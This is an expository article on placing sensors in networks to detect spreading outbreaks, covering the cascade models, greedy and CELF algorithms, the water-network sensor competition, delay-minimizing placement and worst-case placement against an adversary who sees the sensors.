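# Placing Monitors on a Network Against an Adversary Who Controls the Outbreak

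## Cascades, monitors and the order of play

Outbreak detection on networks is the problem of placing a limited number of monitors so that something that spreads from node to node reaches one of them early. It may be a contaminant in a city's water pipes, a worm in an office's computers, or a harmful message passed among AI agents. The defender can rarely watch every node, so she has to choose. Haghtalab, Laszka and colleagues (2017) point out in *Monitoring stealthy diffusion* that thorough monitoring of even one computer takes money and specialists' time.

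The mathematics comes from marketing. In 2003 Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, asked which few customers a company should give free samples to so that word of mouth carries a product as far as possible. Researchers on outbreak detection kept the model of spread but asked how a defender can intercept a cascade that somebody else starts. The difficulty depends mostly on who starts the cascade and what he knows about the defender's plan.

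### How a cascade spreads

A graph is a set of nodes with edges (links) between some pairs of them. Each edge from a node v to a node w has an edge probability, the chance that v, once infected, passes the infection to w.

In the independent cascade model, as Kempe and colleagues describe it, a cascade starts from a set of infected nodes called seeds. A node v that becomes infected at step t gets a single chance to infect each neighbour w that is still healthy, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of everything that happened before. If the attempt succeeds, w becomes infected at step t + 1. The cascade ends at the first step with no new infections.

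When two infected nodes attack the same neighbour in the same step, the order of their attempts does not change the outcome. Kempe and colleagues observe that it makes no difference when the coin for an edge is flipped, so we can flip the coins for all edges before the cascade starts. An edge is live if its coin came up a success and blocked otherwise. All the chance is in the draw of live edges. Once that draw is made, a node ends up infected exactly when a path of live edges leads to it from a seed.

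Suppose a network has three nodes s, u and t, with edges from s to u, from u to t and from s to t. Each edge is live independently with probability 1/2, so there are eight equally likely outcomes. A cascade that starts at s reaches t in the four outcomes where the edge from s to t is live, and in one more where that edge is blocked and the other two are live. The probability that the cascade reaches t is therefore 5/8.

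A worm can attack the same machine repeatedly, so Haghtalab and colleagues also study a repeated independent cascade model, in which every infected node tries to infect each healthy neighbour in every round. Transmission along any edge with a probability above zero eventually succeeds, so every node in a connected network ends up infected. The cascade's final size is therefore fixed, but which node it reaches first still varies. Infection takes two rounds on average to cross an edge with probability 0.5 and ten to cross an edge with probability 0.1. The live-edge view still applies if a waiting time is drawn for each edge in advance instead of flipping a coin, and the infection then reaches each node by the quickest route.

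### What a monitor detects

A monitor is a node that raises an alarm when the cascade reaches it. The budget, k, is the number of monitors that the defender may place. In the basic model a monitor never misses a cascade that reaches it and never raises a false alarm.

Krause, McMahan and colleagues, in *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, start from a list of scenarios, each a way for an outbreak to begin and spread. For each scenario, they record the time the outbreak reaches each node, or infinity if it never does. A set of monitors detects the outbreak when it first reaches one of them. The defender's payoff is the harm avoided by detecting the outbreak at that time rather than never. If a contaminant would reach 1,000 households undetected and the alarm sounds after 200, her payoff is 800. A simpler payoff is 1 if any monitor detects the outbreak and 0 otherwise,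 which makes her average payoff the probability of detection.

A small network shows these definitions at work. It has three possible seeds, a, b and c, and three sites where a monitor may stand, x, y and z. Every edge has probability 1:

| Seed | Sites that the cascade reaches |
|---|---|
| a | x and z |
| b | x and y |
| c | y and z |

Suppose the defender has one monitor and the outbreak starts at a, b or c with equal probability. A monitor at x detects cascades from a and b but not c, so it detects the outbreak with probability 2/3. The other two sites give the same probability. Since the edges never fail, the only randomness in this network is in the choice of seed and, if the defender wishes, the choice of site.

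The same network shows submodularity, or diminishing returns, on which nearly all the algorithms in this field depend. A monitor at y adds 2/3 to the detection probability if it is the first. If x already has one, y adds only 1/3, because the cascade from b was covered before. If x and z both have monitors, y adds nothing. In general, let F(A) be the payoff from a set A of monitors. F is submodular if, whenever A is contained in a larger set B and v is a node outside B,

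F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B).

*Tools for large graph mining* (Leskovec and Faloutsos, 2008) gives the size of a union of sets as the natural example, and detection has this form. Once the coins are flipped, each monitor covers a set of seeds, and two monitors cover the union of their sets, with shared seeds counted only once.

### What a computer can and cannot work out

Anyone can solve the three-site network by eye, but a defender who must pick 20 sites out of 1,000 has more than 10^41 sets to compare, too many for any computer to check. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that an algorithm is usually considered efficient if its running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the input. If the time grows exponentially, solving even modest inputs soon takes longer than the lifetime of the universe.

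Choosing the best k monitors is NP-hard even when the outbreak is random. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Whether such algorithms exist is the question of P versus NP, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described as still unsolved at the end of November 2026. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI proved in October that the exponential-time hypothesis, under which a standard NP-hard problem needs time exponential in its size, is false. Exact answers may therefore come within reach for larger networks than researchers had assumed. But a running time can be far below exponential and still exceed every polynomial, so "NP-hard" still means that nobody has an efficient exact method and that finding one would settle P versus NP.

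Evaluating a given set of monitors is hard in a different way. Problems in the class #P (read "sharp P") involve counting solutions, while those in NP involve deciding whether one exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Chen, Wang and Wang (2010), in *Scalable Influence Maximization for Prevalent Viral Marketing in Large-Scale Social Networks*, proved that computing the expected size of a cascade is #P-hard, and the three-node network above illustrates their argument. Starting from s, the expected number of infected nodes is 1 + 1/2 + 5/8, or 2.125. Attaching a new node to t by an edge that always succeeds raises this to 2.75. The difference, 5/8, is the probability that s reaches t. Multiplying it by the eight possible coin outcomes gives 5, the number of ways of keeping or deleting edges that leave s connected to t. A method for computing cascade sizes exactly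 could therefore also count connecting subgraphs, a problem already known to be #P-complete (among the hardest in the class). Tang (2018), in *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion*, extends the result to monitors. With one seed at s and one monitor at t, the detection probability is also 5/8.

This second kind of hardness matters less in practice, because simulation can estimate the detection probability. By the bound that Haghtalab and colleagues use, about 26,500 simulated cascades are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, regardless of the network's size. Each run takes longer on a larger network, though, and an error of one percentage point is too large to be useful when the probability is one in a million. The hardness of choosing the monitors is more difficult to avoid, and researchers have responded with two kinds of guarantee.

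The first is an approximation factor, the fraction of the best possible value that an efficient algorithm is guaranteed to reach on every input. For a single submodular payoff that never falls when monitors are added, the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the monitor that increases the payoff most, has a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Typical results may be much better. For some versions of the problem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the optimum unless P = NP.

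The usual fallback is an extra-budget guarantee, which lets the algorithm place more than k monitors to match, or nearly match, the best plan with k. Krause, McMahan and colleagues give a guarantee of this type in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, using at most αk monitors, where α depends on the instance. If k is 10 and α is 3, the defender may need 30 monitors to be sure of doing as well as the best possible 10. The guarantee does not cover how those 30 compare with the best possible 30, and it does not apply to a defender who can place only 10.

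### Who moves first

A defender usually has to install her monitors before the outbreak, and an adversary may be able to find out where they are. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower observes it and responds. Conitzer stresses both that the leader must be unable to go back on her choice and that the follower must see it before he acts. In most monitoring games the payoffs are also zero-sum, so the adversary gains whatever the defender loses, and he responds with the scenario that is worst for her.

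A fixed placement is a single set of monitors, which the adversary sees. F_i(A) is the defender's payoff when she places the set A and he chooses scenario i. The worst-case value of A is the smallest F_i(A) over all the scenarios open to him, and her problem is to find a set of at most k nodes that maximizes this value.

With a randomised placement, she instead commits to a probability distribution over sets and draws one of them. The adversary knows the distribution but not the draw. Each of his scenarios gives her an average payoff across the sets she might have drawn, and her worst-case value is now the smallest of these averages. Randomising can help her only if he does not know the draw when he acts. If he does, he can tailor his reply to each set as he would to a fixed placement, and the average of the resulting payoffs cannot exceed the best of them. Conitzer makes the general point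 that a leader has no reason to randomise over commitments that the follower will see.

A placement drawn at random therefore counts as randomised only if the adversary cannot learn the result before he strikes. If a water company picks its sensor sites by lottery and then bolts the sensors to the pipes for ten years, its placement is fixed, at least against an adversary who can inspect the pipes. A security team that draws a new list of watched machines every night has a randomised placement as long as an intruder cannot learn that night's list before he strikes.

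### Four levels of adversary

The adversaries in this literature differ in what they control and in what they need to achieve.

| Level | Who chooses the scenario | When the defender succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random outbreak | Chance, with known probabilities | A monitor detects the outbreak, preferably early |
| 2. Adversary who sees the sensors | An adversary who picks the seed after learning her plan | As at level 1 |
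| 3. Adversary who must stay undetected | As at level 2 | A monitor detects the outbreak before he reaches his goal |
| 4. Adversary who also sets edge probabilities | An adversary who picks seeds and alters some edges | As at level 3 |

Levels 1 and 2 can use the same monitors, scenarios and payoffs. Krause and colleagues write the level-1 objective as the probability-weighted average of the payoffs over scenarios, and the level-2 objective as the minimum payoff. They consider the minimum far more relevant to computer security. This is reasonable for a deliberate attack, but random pipe bursts don't depend on where the sensors are.

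At level 3, detection is no longer enough, because an alarm can come too late. Haghtalab and colleagues contrast two worms. Code Red defaced the websites on the servers it infected, which revealed the infection at once, but this did not matter because the worm was meant to spread widely. Stuxnet was aimed at uranium-enrichment equipment in Iran and had to remain hidden until it got there. In their model, the adversary has one target node and wins if the infection reaches that node no later than it reaches the first monitor.

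Tang replaces the single target with two numbers, α and β. The attack succeeds if the outbreak reaches α nodes and no monitor detects it before it reaches β. With α = 100 and β = 20, an alarm at the fifteenth infection stops the attack from succeeding, but an alarm at the fiftieth is too late. The defender also succeeds if the outbreak dies out after 60 infections, even if no monitor ever detected it. Under either definition, extra seeds speed the cascade towards both its goal and the monitors, a trade-off that the marketing problem does not have.

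The levels are less strictly ordered than they appear in the table. Haghtalab and colleagues also analyse the hidden race to a target when the seed is random, which combines the randomness of level 1 with the goal of level 3. From level 2 upwards, the defender's placement may be fixed, as in their model, or randomised, as in Tang's.

Tang adds level 4, in which the adversary may choose up to a set number of seeds and also change the probabilities on a limited number of edges, each within its own interval. For instance, an attacker might raise the chance of transmission along some links by sending a phishing email that promises people a reward for forwarding an infected file to their friends. Because a probability can take any value in its interval, there are infinitely many scenarios, whereas choosing only seeds gives finitely many. Level 3 is the special case in which every interval is a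 single point, so any worst-case value the defender can guarantee against Tang's adversary also holds against the weaker adversary of level 3.

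## Sensor placement for random outbreaks

Against a random outbreak (level 1 in the table above), the defender wants one fixed placement that does well on average. The standard treatment is *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* (Leskovec et al., 2007), which uses one method to detect both contaminants in water pipes and news stories spreading among blogs. *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks* (Krause et al., 2008) works out the mathematics for the water case.

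### Three objectives, one formula

A defender may want to detect as many outbreaks as possible (detection likelihood), to detect them soon (detection time), or to keep down the number of people harmed before the alarm (population affected). All three fit one formula. Let T(A, i) be the time at which the first monitor in the set A detects scenario i, or infinity if none ever does. Let π_i(t) be the penalty for detecting scenario i at time t. The penalty may never fall as t grows, so a later alarm is never better than an earlier one. Her payoff in scenario i, the harm avoided, is then the penalty reduction

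R_i(A) = π_i(∞) − π_i(T(A, i)),

and she maximizes its average R(A) = Σ P(i) R_i(A), where P(i) is the probability of scenario i. The objectives differ only in the penalty:

| Objective | Penalty for detection at time t | Penalty for a missed outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Detection likelihood | 0 | 1 |
| Detection time | t | A fixed large number, such as the length of the simulation |
| Population affected | People affected by time t | People affected by the end |

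Krause and colleagues prove that R is submodular whatever the penalty. Take one scenario, a set A contained in a larger set B, and a new monitor s. There are three cases:

- If s detects the outbreak no earlier than A does, it adds nothing to A. It adds nothing to B either, since B detects at least as early as A.
- If s is earlier than A but not earlier than B, it may add something to A and still adds nothing to B.
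- If s is earlier than B, both sets now detect the outbreak at the same moment and end with the same payoff. A started from a payoff no higher than B's, so A gains at least as much.

An average of submodular functions is submodular, so the result for one scenario also holds for the average over all scenarios. The proof makes no assumption about how the outbreak spreads and uses only a list of scenarios and the time at which each one reaches each node. Those times can come from the independent cascade model, a simulator of water flow or a year of blog posts. If each monitor may fail with some known probability, the defender can average over the patterns of failure as well, and the payoff stays submodular.

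### Why the greedy algorithm reaches 63%

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the greedy algorithm's factor of 1 − 1/e in 1978. Suppose the algorithm has placed a set A so far, and let A* be the best set of k monitors. Adding all of A* to A would raise the payoff to at least R(A*). Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each member of A* to A on its own sum to at least the gain from adding them all together. At least one of these k monitors would therefore close at least 1/k of the gap between R(A) and R(A*). The greedy algorithm adds the best monitor available, so it closes at least as much.

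Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the previous gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times R(A*), and the factor (1 − 1/k)^k is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. With ten monitors, the factor is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the algorithm reaches at least 65% of the best payoff. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best payoff for every budget.

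The same argument gives a check on any finished placement, whichever method produced it. The gain from an unused site is the amount a monitor there would add to the current payoff. The best possible payoff cannot exceed the current payoff plus the sum of the k largest gains. Krause and colleagues call this an online bound because it depends on the particular network, and it is often much tighter than the 63% guarantee. On a water network of 12,527 nodes, it showed that 20 greedily placed sensors achieved at least 95% of the best possible score for contaminated water consumed and at least 80% for detection time.

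### Sensors that differ in cost

Drilling into a buried pipe costs more than fitting a sensor at an accessible junction, and a blog with 50 posts a day takes longer to read than one with two. When sites differ in this way and the budget is a sum of money, the plain greedy algorithm can fail badly. Suppose the defender has 100 units to spend. One site costs 100 and detects ten outbreaks, and each of 100 other sites costs 1 and detects nine outbreaks that no other site detects. A greedy algorithm that ignores cost spends the whole budget on the expensive site and detects ten outbreaks, although buying the 100 cheaper sites would have detected 900.

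Ranking sites by payoff per unit of cost instead can fail just as badly. Leskovec gives an example with two sites. Suppose one costs 1 and yields a payoff of 2, while the other costs the whole budget of 100 and yields 100. The algorithm buys the cheaper site first because it has the better ratio, and can then no longer afford the other. It ends with a payoff of 2 instead of 100, and shrinking the cheaper site's cost and payoff in proportion makes the result arbitrarily close to 0.

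CELF, short for cost-effective lazy forward selection, runs both versions and keeps the better result, which guarantees at least half of 1 − 1/e, or about 32%, of the best payoff. When the ratio version first picks a site it cannot afford, that site and the sites already bought would together reach at least 1 − 1/e of the best payoff, so either the new site alone or the earlier purchases must reach half of that. The new site alone is worth no more than the best single site, which the cost-blind version buys first. Krause and colleagues note that a slower algorithm, which combines the greedy method with a partial search through small starting sets, guarantees the full 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

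The "lazy" part of CELF lets it choose exactly the same sites as a plain greedy algorithm with less computation. The plain algorithm recomputes the gain from every unused site in every round. Most of this work is unnecessary because, with diminishing returns, a site's gain never grows from one round to the next. CELF keeps the old gains in a sorted list and recomputes only the one at the top. Suppose the old gains are 8, 5 and 4. If the first is now 6, the other two cannot beat it, so CELF takes that site without recomputing them. If the first is now 3, that site moves down the list and CELF recomputes the gain from the next one.

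### The water networks

In August 2006 the organizers of a symposium in Cincinnati invited engineers and computer scientists to place sensors on two real water systems, disguised for security. Ostfeld, Uber and colleagues (2008) report the results in *The Battle of the Water Sensor Networks (BWSN)*. Fifteen teams submitted designs with five and with 20 sensors. The organizers scored them on the three objectives above and on the volume of contaminated water consumed, and varied the length of the injection, the delay before the utility responds and the number of injection points. The larger system, which has 12,527 nodes including sources and tanks, has served as a benchmark ever since, including for the worst-case placements in the next section.

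Krause and his co-authors simulated all of the roughly 3.6 million scenarios that the rules defined for the larger network, each an injection at one node starting at one of 288 times in a day. One simulation took about four seconds, so the full set would have taken a single computer 170 days, and it took 20 desktop machines about nine. They reduced the raw output from 47 terabytes to 16 gigabytes, without losing any information used to compute the objectives, by storing only detection times and penalties and leaving out the sites that the contaminant never reached in each scenario. Lazy evaluation then made placing 20 sensors about 30 times faster, so that it took less than an hour.

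Simulating every scenario was worthwhile because the damage varies so much between them. Most injections in the larger network stay local, and the average one contaminates about 2% of the network. A few spread across a large part of it, and a small random sample of scenarios would probably miss them.

The organizers declared no winner, because a design that detects more outbreaks may detect them later. Instead, they counted how often each team's design was non-dominated, meaning that no rival was better on the objectives compared. The greedy entry was non-dominated in 26 of 30 comparisons, and the entry by Berry and colleagues was second with 21. With five sensors on the larger network, the two teams found the same placement using different methods.

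Krause and colleagues found that simple rules, such as placing sensors at the nodes with the most pipes, the most people or the greatest flow, did not do significantly better than choosing nodes at random. On a third network, a real metropolitan system of about 21,000 nodes, random placements needed 21 sensors for their median score to match that of five greedily placed sensors. The greedy algorithm also did far better than its guarantee in the cases that could be checked. On the smaller competition network, of 129 nodes, it found the exact optimum for detection time for up to six sensors.

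The best placement depends heavily on the objective. With 20 sensors on the larger network, a placement optimized for the population affected reduces that number by 83% but detects only 34% of the contaminations. A placement optimized for detection likelihood detects 45% but only halves the number of people affected. A compromise detects 42% and reduces the average number of people affected from 1,534 to 334.

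The competition also exposed a difficulty with detection time, which the organizers averaged over detected outbreaks only. By that measure, the fastest design for five sensors on the smaller network took 391 minutes, but it detected just 24% of outbreaks. The greedy entry took 842 minutes and detected 76%. Krause's team objected at the time that leaving out missed outbreaks could hide critical ones. Ostfeld and colleagues defend the choice, arguing that including them distorts the objective in the opposite direction. A small leak at the edge of the network that no sensor detects would count as an enormous delay, so an optimizer would place sensors further out to catch trivial leaks, even though sensors near the centre would detect serious outbreaks sooner. Neither convention is satisfactory. The population objective avoids the problem, because a small leak harms few people however long it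 lasts.

### The blogs

Choosing which blogs to follow in order to hear of big stories early is a placement problem. Leskovec and his co-authors collected ten million posts from 45,000 blogs over a year and followed the hyperlinks between them to recover 350,000 cascades. CELF ran 700 times faster than the plain greedy algorithm. Its placements were within 13% of the best possible according to the online bound, whereas the general guarantee allows a shortfall of 37%.

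If the limit is on the number of blogs, the algorithm chooses large political blogs such as Instapundit. If the limit is on the number of posts to read, it chooses many small blogs that each take part in few cascades. Leskovec found good selections between these extremes, with few blogs and few posts.

Another drawback of the small blogs was that the next year's stories might not pass through them. They looked valuable because they had happened to catch certain stories in the past year. Limiting the choice to larger blogs gave better results on future cascades. The 63% guarantee covers only the listed scenarios and their probabilities, so it does not extend to future outbreaks that follow different routes.

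### A good share of the time saved can be a long delay

Maximizing the penalty reduction and minimizing the penalty have the same optimal solutions, but the 63% guarantee for approximate solutions applies only to the penalty reduction.

In a network of 1,000 nodes where a missed outbreak counts as 1,001 steps, a best placement with a mean delay of 2 steps saves 999. The greedy algorithm guarantees at least 63.2% of that saving, or about 631 steps. This guarantee allows a mean delay of about 370 steps, 185 times the best.

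In 2008, Krause and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor for minimizing a general penalty unless P = NP. Their proof uses detection likelihood, where the penalty is the share of outbreaks missed. If some placement detects every outbreak, the lowest possible penalty is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. An algorithm with a guaranteed factor would therefore have to find a perfect placement whenever one exists, which is NP-hard.

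Whether a guarantee on the harm or on the benefit is better depends on how much harm the sensors can prevent. Hart, Murray and Phillips (2011), in *Minimize Impact or Maximize Benefit*, imagine contaminations that kill 1,000 people on average without sensors. If the best placement reduces this to 100, a method that comes within 10% of the fewest deaths allows up to 110, while one that comes within 10% of the most lives saved allows up to 190. If the best placement only reduces deaths to 900, the first method allows up to 990 and the second up to 910. In general, if both methods have the same factor α (1.1 in this example), the minimizing guarantee is better whenever the best placement cuts the harm below 1/(α + 1) of its level without sensors. For the greedy guarantee, α is 1.58 and the threshold is 39%. Five sensors were enough to reach it on the larger competition network. A utility with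 more sensors than that would prefer a guarantee on the harm itself, if an efficient algorithm could offer one.

*Provable Sensor Sets for Epidemic Detection over Networks with Minimum Delay* (Heavey, Cui and colleagues, 2022) settles how far this is possible for detection time. It counts the source of an outbreak as infected at step 1 and a missed outbreak as detected at step n + 1, where n is the number of nodes. The delay is therefore never zero, so the earlier impossibility proof does not apply.

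They first show that the greedy algorithm can do badly. Their example has a budget of two monitors and four equally likely cascades. Two "early" sites each lie two steps from the source in two cascades and miss the other two, but together they cover all four. Two "late" sites lie further along the path of every cascade, each n/32 steps from the source in two cascades and n/8 steps in the other two. With n = 1,024, those distances are 32 and 128. The greedy algorithm starts with a late site, because an early one misses half the cascades and each miss counts as 1,025 steps. It then adds the other late site, which reduces the average detection time slightly more than an early one would. The two late sites detect every cascade at step 33, whereas the two early sites would have detected it at step 3.

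The greedy algorithm saves 992 of a possible 1,022 steps, or 97%, which is an excellent result by the measure it maximizes. But its delay is 11 times the best possible, and this ratio grows in proportion to n while the saving stays near 97%.

### Why no efficient algorithm can do much better

Heavey and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, for every constant γ ≥ 2 no efficient algorithm, greedy or otherwise, can guarantee a delay within a factor of order n^(1 − 1/γ) of the best possible. With γ = 2 this rules out a factor of order √n, and with γ = 10 a factor of order n^0.9.

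The proof starts from hitting set, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some k elements include at least one member of every set in a given collection. Suppose there are r elements and about as many sets. Heavey and colleagues build a network with a node for each set and each element, and attach a tail, a path of r^γ further nodes, to each element's node. Each set has one cascade, which starts at the set's node, reaches the nodes of its elements at step 2 and then runs down their tails.

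If k elements hit every set, monitors on those elements detect every cascade at step 2, so the best mean delay is at most 2. If no k elements do, any k monitors miss at least one cascade, because k monitors that covered every cascade could be turned into a hitting set by moving each monitor on a tail to its element and each monitor on a set's node to one of that set's elements. A missed cascade counts as n + 1 steps, and the tails make n so large that even one miss, averaged over all the cascades, gives a mean delay of order n^(1 − 1/γ) or more. An efficient algorithm with a smaller approximation factor could therefore tell the two cases apart and so solve the hitting set problem.

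### ROUNDSENSOR

Since no efficient algorithm can guarantee a short delay within the budget, Heavey and colleagues exceed the budget. Their algorithm, ROUNDSENSOR, first allows fractions of a monitor. A node might hold 0.3 of one, and a cascade might be 0.3 detected at step 2 and 0.7 at step 5. Minimizing the mean delay then becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Its solution has a mean delay no greater than that of the best real placement, because every real placement is also a permitted fractional one.

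The algorithm then multiplies each fraction by log(n + 1) · log(Nn), where N is the number of cascades, caps the result at 1, and places a monitor at the node with that probability. This works because the possible detection times can be divided into only about log n intervals that double in length (step 1, steps 2 to 3, steps 4 to 7 and so on), so for each cascade at least one interval must hold a 1/log(n + 1) share of the fractional detection. After the multiplication, the nodes that the cascade reaches in that interval hold at least log(Nn) monitors on average, and the chance that none of these nodes gets a monitor is at most 1/(Nn). With high probability, every cascade therefore reaches a monitor in its interval. The mean delay is then within a factor of order log n of the best, and the number of monitors exceeds the budget by a factor of order log² n.

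This is an extra-budget guarantee, and it is weak for networks of moderate size. With 1,000 nodes and 1,000 cascades, the multiplier is about 100 or more, depending on the base of the logarithm, so a defender who budgets for ten monitors might need one at every node.

In practice the algorithm needed far fewer monitors. Heavey and colleagues tested it on several networks, including contact networks of patients and staff at hospitals in Lyon and Virginia. Two of these came from medical records at the University of Virginia, one with 10,789 people from before the COVID-19 pandemic and one with 9,949 from during it. In the reported runs, ROUNDSENSOR exceeded the budget by at most 35%, and its delay was less than 1.5 times the fractional solution's, so also less than 1.5 times the best possible. With the same number of monitors, its mean delay on the pandemic network was up to 9% lower than the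 greedy algorithm's. That gain is useful but small compared with the factor of 11 in the constructed example, so the greedy algorithm was far from its worst case on this network. The delay depended much more on the chance of transmission per contact than on the number of monitors.

### Work since 2025

The figure of 370 steps depends on the choice to count a miss as n + 1. *Message passing for epidemiological interventions on networks with loops* (2025) calculates the expected detection time of a set of monitors from equations for the spread, and counts a miss as the network's diameter, the largest distance between any two nodes. Real contact networks often have small diameters. If the 1,000-node network has a diameter of 10 and the best mean delay is still 2, the best placement saves eight steps, the greedy algorithm guarantees about five of them, and the permitted delay falls from 370 to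 about 5. The hardness result still holds because the long tails in Heavey's construction give that network a very large diameter, but few hospitals or offices have contact networks like that.

Otherwise the basic approach has changed little. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (2026), a review from November, describes a method that minimizes expected detection time by maximizing the expected time left to respond. This is penalty reduction under another name, so the same caution about approximate solutions applies. The review also distinguishes early warning from finding the source, because a monitor that detects an outbreak early may still leave many possible origins.

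A different objective leads to different monitors. *Information Theoretic Optimal Surveillance for Epidemic Prevalence in Networks* (2026) aims to estimate an outbreak's size, so it chooses nodes by mutual information, which measures how much knowing their infection status reduces uncertainty about that size. A nurse who is infected in nearly every outbreak is an excellent monitor for detecting outbreaks, but her infection reveals almost nothing about whether ten people are ill or 500.

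All these methods need a map of the network or a record of past cascades. A defender who has neither can use the friendship paradox, which is that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do, because popular people appear on many lists of friends. She picks people at random, asks them to name friends and monitors those friends. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) describes the first real test, in which Christakis and Fowler followed influenza among 744 Harvard undergraduates in 2009 and found that the method gave early warning. In a later study of how awareness of a hurricane spread, the groups of friends became aware up to 26 hours before the comparison groups. The lead was longest when the friends lived inside the hurricane zone and the comparison group outside it, so geography probably explains some of it.

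## An adversary who sees the sensors

A saboteur who knows where a water company keeps its sensors will not choose his injection point at random. He will look for a place from which the contaminant reaches no sensor, or reaches one too late to matter, so the average over all scenarios is a poor guide to the harm he will do. Krause and colleagues formulated the defender's problem in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* (2007). With F_i(A) again standing for her payoff from the set of monitors A in scenario i, she should

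maximize min_i F_i(A) over all sets A of at most k nodes.

If transmission along the edges is random, the adversary picks the seed but does not control the transmission. F_i(A) is then an average over the random outcomes, and each F_i is submodular for the same reason as before.

In the three-site network, one fixed monitor has a worst-case value of 0, because a monitor at any site misses the cascade from one of the three seeds, and the adversary starts there. Monitors at any two sites detect cascades from all three seeds, so the worst-case value rises to 1. Against a random outbreak, the second monitor raises the detection probability only from 2/3 to 1. A defender with one monitor could also do better by choosing its site at random and hiding the choice from the adversary.

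### Why the greedy algorithm fails

The minimum of several submodular payoffs is generally not submodular. In the three-site network, a monitor at y adds nothing when no other site has a monitor, but adds 1 when x already has one. This is the opposite of diminishing returns, which the greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee depends on.

Krause and colleagues give an example with two scenarios and four sites in which the greedy algorithm does arbitrarily badly. With numbers filled in, the payoffs (in households saved) are:

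| Monitors | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| t₁ or t₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s₁ and t₁ | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| t₁ and t₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| s₁ and s₂ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a budget of two, the greedy algorithm first picks t₁ (or t₂, which is just as good), because s₁ or s₂ alone would save no households in the worst case. It then adds the other t site, because adding s₁ or s₂ would still save only one household in the worst case. The greedy placement therefore saves two households in the worst case, while the best placement saves 1,000. If we replace 1,000 with a larger number, the ratio of the greedy result to the best one gets as close to zero as we like.

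Two simple fixes have weak guarantees. Udwani (2017), in *Multi-objective Maximization of Monotone Submodular Functions with Cardinality Constraint*, considers running the greedy algorithm on a fixed weighted average of the m payoffs, which cannot guarantee more than a fraction of order 1/m. The other fix is to divide the monitors equally among the scenarios and place each share greedily for its own scenario. This guarantees 1 − e^(−1/m) of the best worst-case value, or about 9.5% with ten scenarios, and requires at least one monitor per scenario.

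### Any positive guarantee would solve set cover

Krause and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best worst-case value. This holds even if the fraction is allowed to shrink exponentially as the problem grows.

The reason is a connection with set cover, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some k sets from a given list together contain every element of a collection. (It is the hitting set problem with the roles of sets and elements exchanged.) Given any instance of set cover, we create a site for each set and a scenario for each element. The payoff in scenario i is 1 if a monitor stands at a site whose set contains element i, and 0 otherwise. Each of these payoffs is submodular. If some k sets cover every element, the best worst-case value is 1. Otherwise, every placement leaves some element uncovered, and the adversary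 picks that element's scenario, so the best value is 0.

Suppose an efficient algorithm always found a placement worth at least a billionth of the best value. Whenever a cover existed, the algorithm would return a placement worth more than 0. The only possible values are 0 and 1, so that placement would be a cover. We could therefore decide set cover by running the algorithm and checking its answer.

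Udwani points out that the impossibility result applies only when the number of scenarios m grows at least in proportion to the budget k. When m is much smaller (below k/log³ k), he gives an efficient algorithm whose guarantee approaches the familiar 63% as k grows. It first places every monitor that makes a large difference in some scenario. It then finds a fractional placement that does well in all the scenarios at once, and randomly rounds it to whole monitors. Because none of the remaining monitors matters much by itself, the rounding is unlikely to leave any scenario's payoff far below its average.

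These guarantees are of little use for the budgets in outbreak detection. Even with two scenarios, Udwani's formula gives no guarantee until the budget exceeds about 340 monitors. His algorithm's running time grows roughly as the eighth power of the number of nodes, though he also offers a much faster version with a limiting guarantee of about 40%. *An Asymptotically Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Multiobjective Submodular Maximization at Scale* (2025) also restricts the number of scenarios, assuming a budget at least as large as the number of objectives. That assumption is reasonable for a utility that wants to balance detection time against population affected, but a utility with 20 sensors and thousands of possible injection points does not meet it.

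### SATURATE

In their work on water networks, Krause and colleagues at first replaced the minimum with a smoother objective. They transformed each scenario's payoff R into 1 − exp(−R/τ), where τ sets the scale, and maximized the average. With τ = 1, raising a payoff from 0 to 1 adds 0.63 to the transformed payoff, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. The greedy algorithm therefore tends to pick sensors that help the scenarios with the lowest payoffs. The transformed average is submodular, but a high average does not guarantee a high minimum.

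SATURATE, the algorithm that Krause and colleagues introduced in 2007, does give a guarantee, at the price of extra monitors. It starts from a target c and looks for a small set of monitors that achieves a payoff of at least c in every scenario. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Truncate each payoff at c, replacing F_i(A) with min{F_i(A), c}. A scenario that has reached the target earns no further credit.
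2. Average the truncated payoffs over all m scenarios. The average equals c exactly when every scenario has reached c.
3. Add monitors greedily, each time taking the one that raises this average most, until the average reaches c.
4. If this takes more than αk monitors, where α is the permitted excess over the budget, lower the target. Otherwise keep the placement and raise the target. Each new target is halfway between the highest that has succeeded and the lowest that has failed.

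Truncation and averaging both preserve submodularity, so Step 3 works with a single submodular function even though the minimum itself is not submodular. The greedy algorithm is reliable for such a function.

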